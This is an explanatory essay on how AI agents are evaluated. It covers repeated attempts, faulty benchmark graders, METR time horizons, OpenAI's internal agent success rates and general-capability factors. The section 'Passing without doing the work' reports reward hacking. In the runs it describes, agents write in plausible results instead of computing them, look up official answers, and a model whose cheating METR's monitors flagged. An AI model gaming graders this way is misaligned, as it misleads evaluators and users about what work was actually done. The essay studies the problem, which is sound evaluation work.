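AISI's agents also had help that a real job rarely provides. In the experiments described in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), agents could submit up to 999 answers per run on five benchmarks. In half of the runs, they learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other half they learned only that it had been saved. Being able to resubmit raised scores on all five benchmarks, even when agents weren't told which answers were correct. The cybersecurity agents always learned whether they had succeeded, so their long horizons apply best to work where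 a reliable check is available.

Extra tokens help much less when an agent can't check its own work. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget.

Developers also let users choose how much a model reasons before it acts, but more reasoning doesn't always help. Kapoor and colleagues found that higher reasoning effort brought no improvement in 21 of 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. These were 2025 models, and the "high" setting for Claude was only 4,096 tokens, so the result may not hold for current models. More recently, Snorkel AI lists results for Astra on a coding benchmark at two effort levels, in slightly different versions of Codex. Astra solved 29.1% of checkpoints at $1.33 each with medium effort, and 31.6% at $3.87 each with extra-high effort. The higher setting solved five more checkpoints out of 196 and cost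 almost three times as much.

Testing several scaffolds, budgets and effort levels quickly becomes expensive. According to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), running one agent once on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks costs a median of about $800, and a single run on GAIA, one of the eight, can cost up to $2,829.

### Once in four tries, or every time

A score also depends on how the tester counts repeated attempts. Suppose an agent has a probability *p* of succeeding on each try, independently of the others. Its chances over *k* tries are

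at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

success every time = *p*^*k*

Researchers often call these pass@*k* and pass^*k*. If *p* is 70% and *k* is 4, the chance that all four tries fail is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, so the agent succeeds at least once 99% of the time. The same agent succeeds all four times only 0.7⁴, or 24%, of the time.

The 99% figure matters to a programmer who can run four attempts, test them automatically and keep one that works. It is misleading if nobody can tell which attempt worked, or if a failed attempt does damage, such as sending a customer the wrong invoice. The 24% figure matters to a company that wants an agent to handle the same kind of request every day without supervision. The 70% figure is the relevant one for a user who makes one request and accepts the result.

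Real attempts aren't independent, however. GPT-5, for example, had mixed results on only about a third of the METR tasks near its time horizon. It always solved about another third and always failed the rest. If it solves the mixed tasks half the time, its average success rate is 50%. If four tries at each task were independent, it would succeed at least once on 94% of tasks and every time on 6%. With this mix of tasks, the figures are about 65% and 35%. Retrying helps less than the formula suggests, but the agent is also more consistent, so it is better to measure both rates directly than to calculate them from an average.

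Several short attempts also can't replace one long attempt. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a fixed number of tokens among separate attempts worked best for answering questions and worst for tasks where the agent has to keep working in the same environment.

Picking the best attempt at each task can inflate a horizon. METR calculated the horizon of a hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent on each task. The result was about 10 hours, at a time when GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. METR warned that this method selects lucky runs after the fact and may include some reward hacking.

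### Faulty graders

A faulty grader can give even a well-run agent the wrong score. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) offers benchmark designers the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Its two main requirements are that an agent should be able to complete a task only if it has the ability being tested, and that the grader should pass the agent only if it has completed the task.

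The researchers applied the checklist to ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven had faults in the tasks, seven had faults in the grading, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results.

| Benchmark | Type of work | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | Airline customer service | An agent that did nothing scored 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | Freelance programming | An agent could score 100% without finishing a job |
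| KernelBench | Code for graphics processors | Scores were 31 percentage points too high |
| WebArena | Using websites | Scores were 5.2% too high |

The τ-bench result arose because some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent is supposed to look up the rules and refuse, but the grader also accepted an empty reply. This let the do-nothing agent beat one based on GPT-4o. Designers can find such faults with little effort by running a do-nothing agent before they publish.

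Zhu and colleagues also cite earlier research on SWE-bench Verified, where some incorrect repairs pass the tests. Correcting for this would change 24% of the top 50 places on the leaderboard.

Graders can also be too strict, as in OSWorld before its repair. On CORE-Bench, Opus 4.5 often solved tasks by valid methods that the designers hadn't expected, and the grader marked its answers wrong. The team had to regrade eight answers and remove a task that relied on a dataset no longer online. Nobody had noticed most of these problems when the benchmark was new, because the best agents scored only about 20%.

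METR found faults in its own task suite when it read failed runs by an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Leaving out seven problematic tasks raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's horizon also rose by about 28%, so the comparison hardly changed. METR cautioned that the correction was biased upwards because it had looked only for faults that caused failures, not for faults that let agents pass.

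### Passing without doing the work

Reward hacking is harder to handle than an ordinary grading error, because it depends on the model's behaviour as well as the test. A grader checks only limited evidence of the work, such as a program's output on a set of examples, so it may pass an agent that supplies output that looks right without writing a program that works. On two benchmarks involving scientific code, Kapoor and colleagues found agents that had written in plausible results instead of calculating them. On another benchmark, agents found the official answers online in eight cases.

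METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, which people then review. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a monitor based on GPT-5 flagged 27 of 385 runs, and reviewers confirmed 14 of those 27. The monitor had caught 95% of known examples from other models, but this doesn't show how well it would catch new kinds.

METR counted the 14 runs as failures. Although these runs were only about 4% of the total, counting them as failures lowered the model's horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes, and the top of the confidence interval from ten hours to six.

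The problem was much worse for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In June 2026, METR reported that it had detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with ReAct. Sol's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs in which it cheated.

| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
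| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

METR's standard practice is to count runs in which the agent cheats as failures. This suits someone who wants finished work, since the agent didn't do what the task asked. But it may understate what the model can do, because the agent might have been able to do the task honestly. Leaving the runs out avoids assuming that it couldn't, but this left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for a horizon this high. Counting the runs as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do.

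METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead judged from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI that Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models. It also thought the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks could affect how often a model cheats, so a different set-up might have produced a different horizon even under the same scoring rule.

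## Do test results carry over to real work?

Turning real work into a test for an AI agent can remove much of the difficulty. Suppose a company's app sometimes charges customers twice. The engineer who looks after the payment code may remember that a colleague changed it last month, ask that colleague why, and learn from the finance team that a late payment is better than a double one. In a benchmark version of the job, the agent gets a folder of code, a paragraph describing the bug, and a script that runs the repaired program on twenty sample payments.

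The benchmark version doesn't require remembering last month or talking to the finance team, and its goal is clear from the start. METR writes its tasks this way to be fair to both the agents and the people it times. The script also can't check whether the next engineer will be able to understand the repair.

### Messier tasks

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure part of this problem by rating METR's longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, with one point for each. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas they thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Among tasks of similar length, each extra point lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points.

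At that rate, going from 3.2 points to 9 would lower success by about 47 percentage points, enough to reduce a 50% chance of success to about 3%. This calculation extends the pattern to tasks messier than any that METR tested, so the true effect could be smaller or larger. But it suggests that a horizon measured on tidy tasks may be a poor guide to performance on a job like writing a paper, even if the job takes no longer than those tasks.

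### When people read the code

Replacing the automatic grader with a person also lowers scores. In a 2025 follow-up, METR gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Developers who knew the projects had taken 1.3 hours per task on average. METR first ran the agent's code against tests the projects' maintainers had written, and it passed 38% of the time. Reviewers then read the passing code to judge whether a maintainer could add it to the project.

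None of the agent's code was ready to use as written. It mostly did what the task asked, but the agent had written too few tests of its own, left gaps in the documentation or ignored the project's formatting rules. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to bring a passing attempt up to standard.

The agent's success rate was 38% by one standard and zero by the other, and neither number measures its usefulness. If the tasks it passed were of average length, a developer who spent 26 minutes repairing each one would still save about 52 minutes per task. Averaged over all the tasks, including the 62% that the agent failed, the saving would be about 20 minutes per task. The developer would spend some of that time finding out which attempts had failed.

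Eighteen tasks and one model from early 2025 are limited evidence, but a later comparison on SWE-bench supports the same conclusion. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers rejected half of the repairs that had passed the benchmark's tests, because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions. Maintainers also reject some work by people, so not all of these rejections reflect shortcomings specific to the agents. In ordinary work, the author of a rejected repair would also read the comments and try again.

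Even so, time horizons could be far shorter if work had to satisfy human reviewers as well as pass automatic tests. If reviewers rejected half of the passing work at every task length, an agent would have to pass every automatic test to succeed 50% of the time. Its 50% time horizon would then be the length of the longest tasks on which it never failed a test. The Remote Labor Index avoids this problem by having people judge all of the finished work.

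### Agents at work inside OpenAI

The tasks people already give agents can also show how well agents do at real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September, reported that agents in the company's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a person. OpenAI followed it in November with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the new estimates of how often agents finished researchers' tasks without human help.

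| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate rose sharply in seven months and nearly tripled on the longer tasks. But agents still failed or needed help on more than half of the tasks that would take a person a morning. A shortage of computing power probably doesn't explain this. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers ran up as much as $23,000 a day in coding-agent costs.

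Nobody timed a person doing these tasks or checked the results against a prepared answer. According to the September report, OpenAI produced an earlier set of success rates, covering January to July, using what it calls an agentic classifier, an AI agent that sorts records of work into categories. The classifier looked for evidence of how each task had turned out, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by its estimate of how long each would take a person.

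An AI classifier can make the same mistakes as other automatic graders. It may record a success when an agent reports that an experiment ran correctly and the researcher moves on without checking, or a failure when a researcher abandons a good result because priorities have changed. OpenAI calls its measurement work preliminary and says success rates are complex to develop and validate.

OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose the classifier labels 46 tasks as successes, 54 as failures and 50 as uncertain. The reported success rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 31% to 64%. The uncertain tasks probably include many with vague goals or results that are hard to check, so the published rates may reflect the part of researchers' work that is better defined and easier to check.

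The rates also depend on which tasks researchers give the agents. In November OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving (running a trained model and delivering its answers to users). If monitoring grew from a quarter to half of a mix of these two task types, the overall success rate would rise from about 39% to 52% without any improvement in the agents. Such a shift is plausible, since OpenAI's September report lists monitoring among the uses that had grown notably since January.

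The mix of tasks can also hide progress. The same report found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, as one would expect when people come to trust a tool. Grouping tasks by human time removes part of this effect, but a three-hour task in October may still be harder than one in March. Without success rates for the same kinds of task in both months, we can't tell which effect was larger.

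Researchers also often help their agents. In the six months before the September report, over half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks involved at least one human intervention, so counting those as successes would more than double the success rate for tasks of that length. The count doesn't distinguish a one-line answer to a question from a correction that rescued the whole task.

How much intervention matters depends on what a company wants from an agent. OpenAI said in September that it had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent that needs help several times a day can meet that description, but it would be a poor substitute for a researcher who works unsupervised for a week. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, and high-level planning made up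 a minimal share of the agents' output, so even these records provide little evidence about work in which the agent has to decide what to do.

### A thirtyfold gap

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used workplace records to argue that METR's graph and forecasts based on it badly overstate what AI can do. Naam, an author and investor, took OpenAI's figures and comparable ones from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon (a document that describes the model and its test results). From each company's figures, he calculated the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time, called the 80% horizon. He then used each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate the 80% horizon that METR's graph would imply, and divided that estimate by the horizon from the company's figures.

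In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that Naam put workplace horizons at about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI.

| Benchmark-based estimate | Times OpenAI's workplace horizon | Times Google's workplace horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Index scores of the same models | 33 | 41 |
| The *AI 2027* forecasting scenario | 111 | 114 |
| The best models on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

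The last row implies a workplace horizon of about 12 minutes for OpenAI, which seems to be the figure before the adjustment.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check of the 16-minute figure. METR's S-shaped curve has two unknowns, so two points determine it. If each group is placed at its geometric midpoint, the 2–4 hour group gives 46% success at 2 hours 50 minutes, and the 4–8 hour group gives 35% at 5 hours 39 minutes. A curve through these points reaches 80% at about 16 minutes.

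| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% workplace horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% workplace horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's 3.6 months, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts did, and Faisal reports that the gap roughly tripled over that time. But both 80% figures in the table lie far outside the range of the two groups used to calculate them, and an error of a few percentage points in either success rate would change them substantially.

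The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on the choice of 80%. Kinniment and colleagues reported 50% horizons of up to 27 hours in November, about 12 times the 2 hours 13 minutes calculated from OpenAI's October figures. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the ratio is about 18. Both ratios are large, but smaller than 33 or 133.

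### Can the gap be explained?

Critics replied to Naam that the Epoch Capabilities Index may not be the right measure for his comparison. Horizons grow exponentially as index scores rise, so a modest error in converting one to the other can double or halve the estimated horizon. But the conversion would have to be off by about five doublings to explain a ratio of 33. The METR 80% horizons in the comparison are also uncertain. Moss's tenfold correction would account for most of the gap, though most of Barry's alternative curves would widen it.

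Another reply is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, in which case their records would be poor evidence about the best agents. This could explain part of the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare the two companies' workplace records with the best models on 1 September, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, which use estimates for the same models as the records. Naam has no comparable records from Anthropic and criticises the company for not publishing them. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Newsroom America describes the published version as heavily redacted.

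Test designers try to remove tasks that nobody can do, but researchers don't know in advance whether their requests are possible. A researcher might ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or to speed up code that is already as fast as it can be. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall.

That lowers the 80% horizon fivefold for an agent whose log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, as in the earlier example of METR's curve. If 20% of requests were impossible, the agent would have to succeed at all the others to reach 80%. A fixed share of impossible or hopelessly vague requests would also explain why the 80% horizon barely moved while the 50% horizon more than doubled, because those requests would keep failing however good the agents became.

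Workplace figures that include impossible requests aren't wrong, because employees do make such requests. A good assistant recognizes them quickly and says so. An agent that spends six hours looking for a bug that doesn't exist wastes that computing time, and falsely claiming to have fixed it is worse. But a record that counts an honest "this can't be done" as a failure understates the agent's usefulness and isn't comparable with a benchmark where every task has a solution.

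Naam attributes the gap to benchmark designers choosing clear-cut tasks that a program can mark. This fits METR's results on messy tasks and on code that people graded. Newsroom America also reports that OpenAI found its models did worse on employees' tasks than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite.

Selection also affects workplace records, because researchers don't give agents a random sample of their work. They may do the easiest tasks themselves because explaining them would take longer. They also write requests expecting to add details later, so an agent that fails when working alone from a two-sentence request might have succeeded with the complete instructions that METR gives.

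METR and OpenAI may not mean the same thing by an hour of human time. METR's times come from newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers in its small comparison. OpenAI's September report gives the estimated time "a human" would take but doesn't specify how well that person knows the project. If that person is an OpenAI researcher, a 16-minute task could take a newcomer between 80 minutes and nearly five hours. That alone could account for most of the gap between the 16-minute figure and the same models' estimated horizons of roughly six to nine hours.

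These explanations overlap, so their effects can't be multiplied together, but they make it hard to treat 33 as the factor by which METR's graph is wrong. Naam has better support for his claim that the graph shouldn't be read as a forecast of what agents will do unsupervised in an office. If an employer gives agents like those in OpenAI's October records tasks that last several hours, they will finish fewer than four out of five without help.

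### Work that depends on judgment

METR's November update included a few tasks that a script could not grade. One asked models to design an evaluation, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. But Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

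Those two statements are hard to reconcile unless a design can meet the quality bar without being useful to METR. For example, a competent design might be of no use to researchers who already have a similar test. Either way, the designs improved over the year, but METR still had no AI-designed evaluation that it wanted to use.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, when it tested Opus 5.5 before its release in September. Scoring a single argument doesn't require days of sustained work, so poor results on such a task suggest weak judgment more than trouble with long tasks.

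A model that does well on hard software tests can still ruin a long task through poor judgment. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved. On a separate, open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. An agent that picks the wrong measure at the start can spend a week improving it without making a technical mistake. METR thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

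*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested research judgment on a larger scale. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them. The researchers discussed their disagreements and could then revise their scores. The final test includes only the 92 pairs of proposals on which researchers reported strong confidence. For each pair, a model has to pick the proposal the researchers preferred.

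Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree 77% of the time. With only 92 pairs, luck typically moves a score by about five points, so Fable 5 may have been only slightly better than guessing. It was probably worse than the researchers, although their preferences could be wrong, since a proposal they all disliked might have led to a discovery.

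Models can also be good at one part of research and poor at another. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI-designed studies in political economy with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. Hall and Myers also mention broader analyses in which AI's "experimental research taste" has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. The term evidently covers different skills in different tests, and a model that is good at choosing the next experiment may still be poor at choosing what to study.

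One likely reason for the unevenness is that developers can use reinforcement learning most easily where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to reward a model for choosing a good research direction, because it may take years to learn whether the choice was good. This delay also makes progress hard to measure. Newsroom America reports that METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, and METR has too few of them to calculate anything like a doubling time.

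## Are these abilities separate from general intelligence?

AI models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even though a model that writes excellent code but designs useless evaluations seems to have several separate abilities. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general ability explained this. If AI models are similar, long tasks and computer use may mostly be expensive ways to measure something that exam questions would also measure.

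### One factor behind many tests

Suppose researchers have scores for many models on five tests. They can find the weighted average of the five scores that accounts for as much of the difference between models as possible, which is called the first principal component. It would account for all of the difference if every test put the models in the same order with the same relative gaps, and for little more than a fifth if scores on the five tests were unrelated. When one component accounts for a large share, researchers call it a general factor.

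In people, the general factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the differences in test scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that it accounted for 90% among 19 AI models on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a related method on 156 models and ten benchmarks, and found that one factor accounted for 75%. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a more varied collection of benchmarks, including some agentic and visual ones, and found that one factor accounted for about half.

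Epoch AI has also measured the rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks, which is 1 if models rank in the same order on both and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Across 17 benchmarks (15 by another count on the same page), the median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.79 means that when two models take two tests, the one that scores higher on the first also scores higher on the second about 80% of the time. With a correlation of 0.68, this happens about 75% of the time. A model's maths results are therefore nearly as useful for predicting its coding results as for predicting its results on another maths test. But Epoch AI's categories were maths, coding, reasoning and "other", so the 0.68 correlation doesn't measure how well any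 of these predicts computer use.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The strength of these correlations led Epoch AI to combine many benchmarks into one number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which resembles item response theory but works with whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

predicted score = σ(*α* · (*C* − *D*))

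Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)) is the S-shaped curve that METR fits to its results. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If *α* is 2, a model one unit above that difficulty should score 88%, and a model one unit below it should score 12%.

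Ho and colleagues fitted all of these numbers together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because the benchmarks overlap, the method can compare two models that never took the same test. Epoch AI converts the results to an index on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. When the index came out, Epoch AI estimated that a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

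Ho and colleagues tested that link by fitting a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models METR had measured, then predicting the horizons of the rest. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation (an *R*² of 0.85), compared with 62% for the typical single benchmark and 75% for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that models answer without using software. This is fairly direct evidence that skill at short problems predicts success on long software tasks.

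The fitted line gives a time horizon in minutes of *e*^(3.69*C* − 4.58), so it can be checked against individual models.

| Model | Capability, *C* | Horizon from the formula | METR, original suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 56 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 94 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 138 minutes |

The errors are about a third at most, which is small when horizons range from seconds to hours but large enough to matter when comparing models of the same generation. GPT-5's horizon is almost five times as long as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's according to the formula, but two and a half times as long according to METR's measurements.

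Anthropic calculates a version of the index using some of its own unpublished benchmarks, and this version fits METR's horizons even more closely. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* reports that it accounts for more than 99% of the variation in those horizons, and uses it to predict horizons of 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR couldn't check either prediction at the time, because its suite gave unreliable results above 16 hours.

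However, the index includes agentic benchmarks, such as SWE-bench Verified and the computer-use test OSWorld, so it is not a pure measure of "raw intelligence". A good match between the index and time horizons therefore shows that one number can summarise many kinds of test, including agentic ones, but not that exam questions alone would give the same number.

### Predicting agents from cheap questions

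In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) tested whether exam-style questions could replace expensive tests of agents. They collected about 60,000 questions from 19 non-agentic benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, coding, planning and reading images. For each of four agentic benchmarks, they chose the 100 questions that best predicted models' scores on it.

For each of the 14 models, the researchers used the other 13 to choose the questions and fit a formula, then predicted that model's agentic score from its answers, so the formula never used the score it was predicting.

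| Agentic benchmark | Average error | Rank correlation | Pairs put in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (research questions) | 5.8 points | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 2.1 points | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (repairs involving images) | 2.2 points | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench (writing tests that expose bugs) | 5.1 points | 0.89 | 90% |

The predictions cost less than a hundredth as much as running the agents, so they would be useful to developers who want to check a model every day during training. The predictions for SWE-bench Verified had the smallest average error but the lowest rank correlation, probably because the models' scores on it were close together. A two-point error can reverse the order of two models that are one point apart.

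The questions that best predicted an agentic score didn't always resemble the work. SWE-bench Verified involves only text and code, but 65 of the 100 questions chosen to predict its scores tested image understanding. Song and colleagues explain that these questions separated the leading models well, while most of the models could already handle the coding questions. This fits the idea of a general factor, since questions about images can predict scores on software repair without testing any part of that skill. But the prediction could fail if a developer improved a model's vision without improving anything else.

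None of the four benchmarks tests computer use through the screen or resembles the week-long projects in MirrorCode or the Remote Labor Index. Song and colleagues warn that prediction errors may be larger for models unlike the 14 they used. PACE is good evidence that performance on fairly short agentic tasks can be predicted from models' answers to questions, but it provides little evidence about much longer tasks.

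### What one number leaves out

After finding the general factor, Epoch AI looked for a pattern in the score differences that this factor didn't explain. The next component has positive weights on The Agent Company (simulated office work), OSWorld and OSUniverse (both computer use), and building factories in the game Factorio. It has negative weights on two vision tests and the hardest tier of the maths benchmark FrontierMath. Models that score high on this component are better at agentic work, and worse at vision and advanced maths, than their general capability would suggest.

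The five models with the highest scores on this component were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI called it "Claudiness". It was only borderline statistically significant, and many of the scores behind it were estimates that filled gaps in the data. Still, it groups long agentic tasks with computer use and separates both from maths. It also puts computer use on the opposite side from vision, even though an agent needs vision to read a screenshot, so these models' gains in computer use were not part of a general improvement in vision.

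Later results make the pattern less likely to be chance. Epoch AI also publishes versions of its index for particular subjects, which keep each benchmark's difficulty fixed and recalculate the models' capabilities using only benchmarks from one subject (*Domain-specific ECI*). *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude models had done better on the software version than on the general index across most generations. But in maths, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general scores, so that weakness may be disappearing.

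An August 2026 extension of the index gives each model four scores instead of one. The data separated into abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work, and older question-answering tests. Software repair tasks and the Remote Labor Index were among the tests that best defined the agentic score. The four-score version was much better than a single score at predicting results it hadn't been fitted to.

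However, those four abilities depend heavily on assumptions. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and repeated runs of the analysis found different sets of abilities until the researchers assumed that new models usually improve on their predecessors and that experts do at least as well as other people. The test-takers also included people, most of whom find abstract puzzles easy and expert science questions nearly impossible, while the reverse is true of many models. Some of the need for four scores therefore comes from differences between people and AI models rather than among the models.

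Large gaps can also appear between models with similar exam results. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) identified six models that scored 86–88% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but differed by up to 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. The comparison is imperfect because the MMLU scores came from base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions, while the SWE-bench scores came from the finished versions. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the extra training the finished versions received.

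Qin and colleagues turned records of successful agents into short questions to predict agentic skill earlier. A question might show the first part of a software repair and ask for the next step. Scores on these questions tracked SWE-bench Verified scores much more closely than MMLU scores did. So short questions can reveal agentic skill, as PACE also found, if they test the right things. General knowledge predicts agentic skill poorly, at least among models that know about the same amount.

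### The same maths with a search added

A more controlled way to separate two abilities is to keep the problem the same and change what the model has to do to solve it. *GSM-Agent* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) did this with maths problems for schoolchildren. In an ordinary version, the model might be told how many pencils Ana bought and how many she gave away, then asked how many she has left. In the agentic version, the model sees only the question and has to search for the facts, which are in separate documents in a database of more than 32,000.

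The researchers kept only problems that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved when given all the documents. Much stronger models could therefore do the arithmetic easily, but they still often failed.

| Model | Correct answers | Average tool calls | Found every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 68% | 13.3 | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 10.0 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 7.4 | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | 2.9 | 25% |
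| DeepSeek-V3 | 19% | 0.9 | 8% |

The low-scoring models mostly stopped searching too soon. DeepSeek-V3 averaged less than one tool call per problem, so it often answered without searching. Models that returned to an earlier line of search after trying another did better, and giving models a tool that encouraged this improved their results.

This is strong evidence that being able to do the maths isn't enough to find the facts it requires. It's weaker evidence about long tasks, because even the model that made the most tool calls averaged only 13. The table also contains models from 2025, and the missing skill may be a habit that later training or a better scaffold could easily supply. Some of the problems may be faulty too, since 12% weren't solved by any model.

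*From Atomic to Agentic* (Kuang, Li and colleagues, August 2026) made a similar comparison with harder maths. It tested whether models could choose the next step of a solution, carry out single steps, and find and repair mistakes. GLM-4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 95.7% on AIME 2025, a maths competition, but Gemini scored higher on all three skills. On finding and repairing mistakes, Gemini scored 48.3 and GLM scored 29.7.

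The planning results are harder to believe. Llama 4 Maverick scored 46.1 on choosing the next step, ahead of GPT-5.2 at 41.0, even though it scored 15.9% on AIME and GPT-5.2 scored 99%. The test probably measures, in part, agreement with one recorded solution, so a strong model loses points for taking a different route. A less likely explanation is that choosing the next step has little to do with solving the problem. Kuang and colleagues also note that they tested the models' underlying skills, not working agents. Their results show that models with equal maths scores can differ in related skills, but not that those differences would carry over to a long task.

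### Screen work arrived later

The best evidence that computer use differs from other abilities is that it has lagged behind them. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons for nine existing benchmarks. The horizons were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes for science questions, maths competitions and software, but 40–100 times shorter for the computer-use tests OSWorld and WebArena. That put computer use about two years behind, though the horizons were growing at similar rates.

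Poor clicking probably explains some of this lag, since OSWorld's creators had traced 75% of the failed examples they examined to inaccurate clicks. But models were also weak on WebArena, where they could read the page as text. METR was cautious about the size of the gap because it had only overall scores for OSWorld and had to assume that success there fell with task length as quickly as on METR's own software tasks.

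The same shortcut gives a rough estimate of the gap between screen work and software tasks at the end of 2026. Claude Opus 5 completed 44% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, which take people a median of 1.6 hours. If its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 for each doubling of task length, its 50% horizon is about an hour and a quarter. The best horizon on METR's newest software tasks was 27 hours, about 22 times as long. The comparison is crude because OSWorld 2.0's tasks are messier than METR's and the two figures may come from different models. It suggests that screen work is still behind, but has improved from tasks of a few minutes to tasks of about an hour.

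In METR's estimates, software tasks were in the same group as maths and science, and their horizons grew at a similar pace. If long software tasks required an ability that developed separately, we would expect them to fall outside this group, as computer use did.

### 97.6% and 21%

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). When the tier came out in July 2025, the best model had solved only about 5% of it. Yet Astra completed only about 21% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index acceptably. This gap could mean that solving hard maths problems and doing a freelancer's job are separate abilities.

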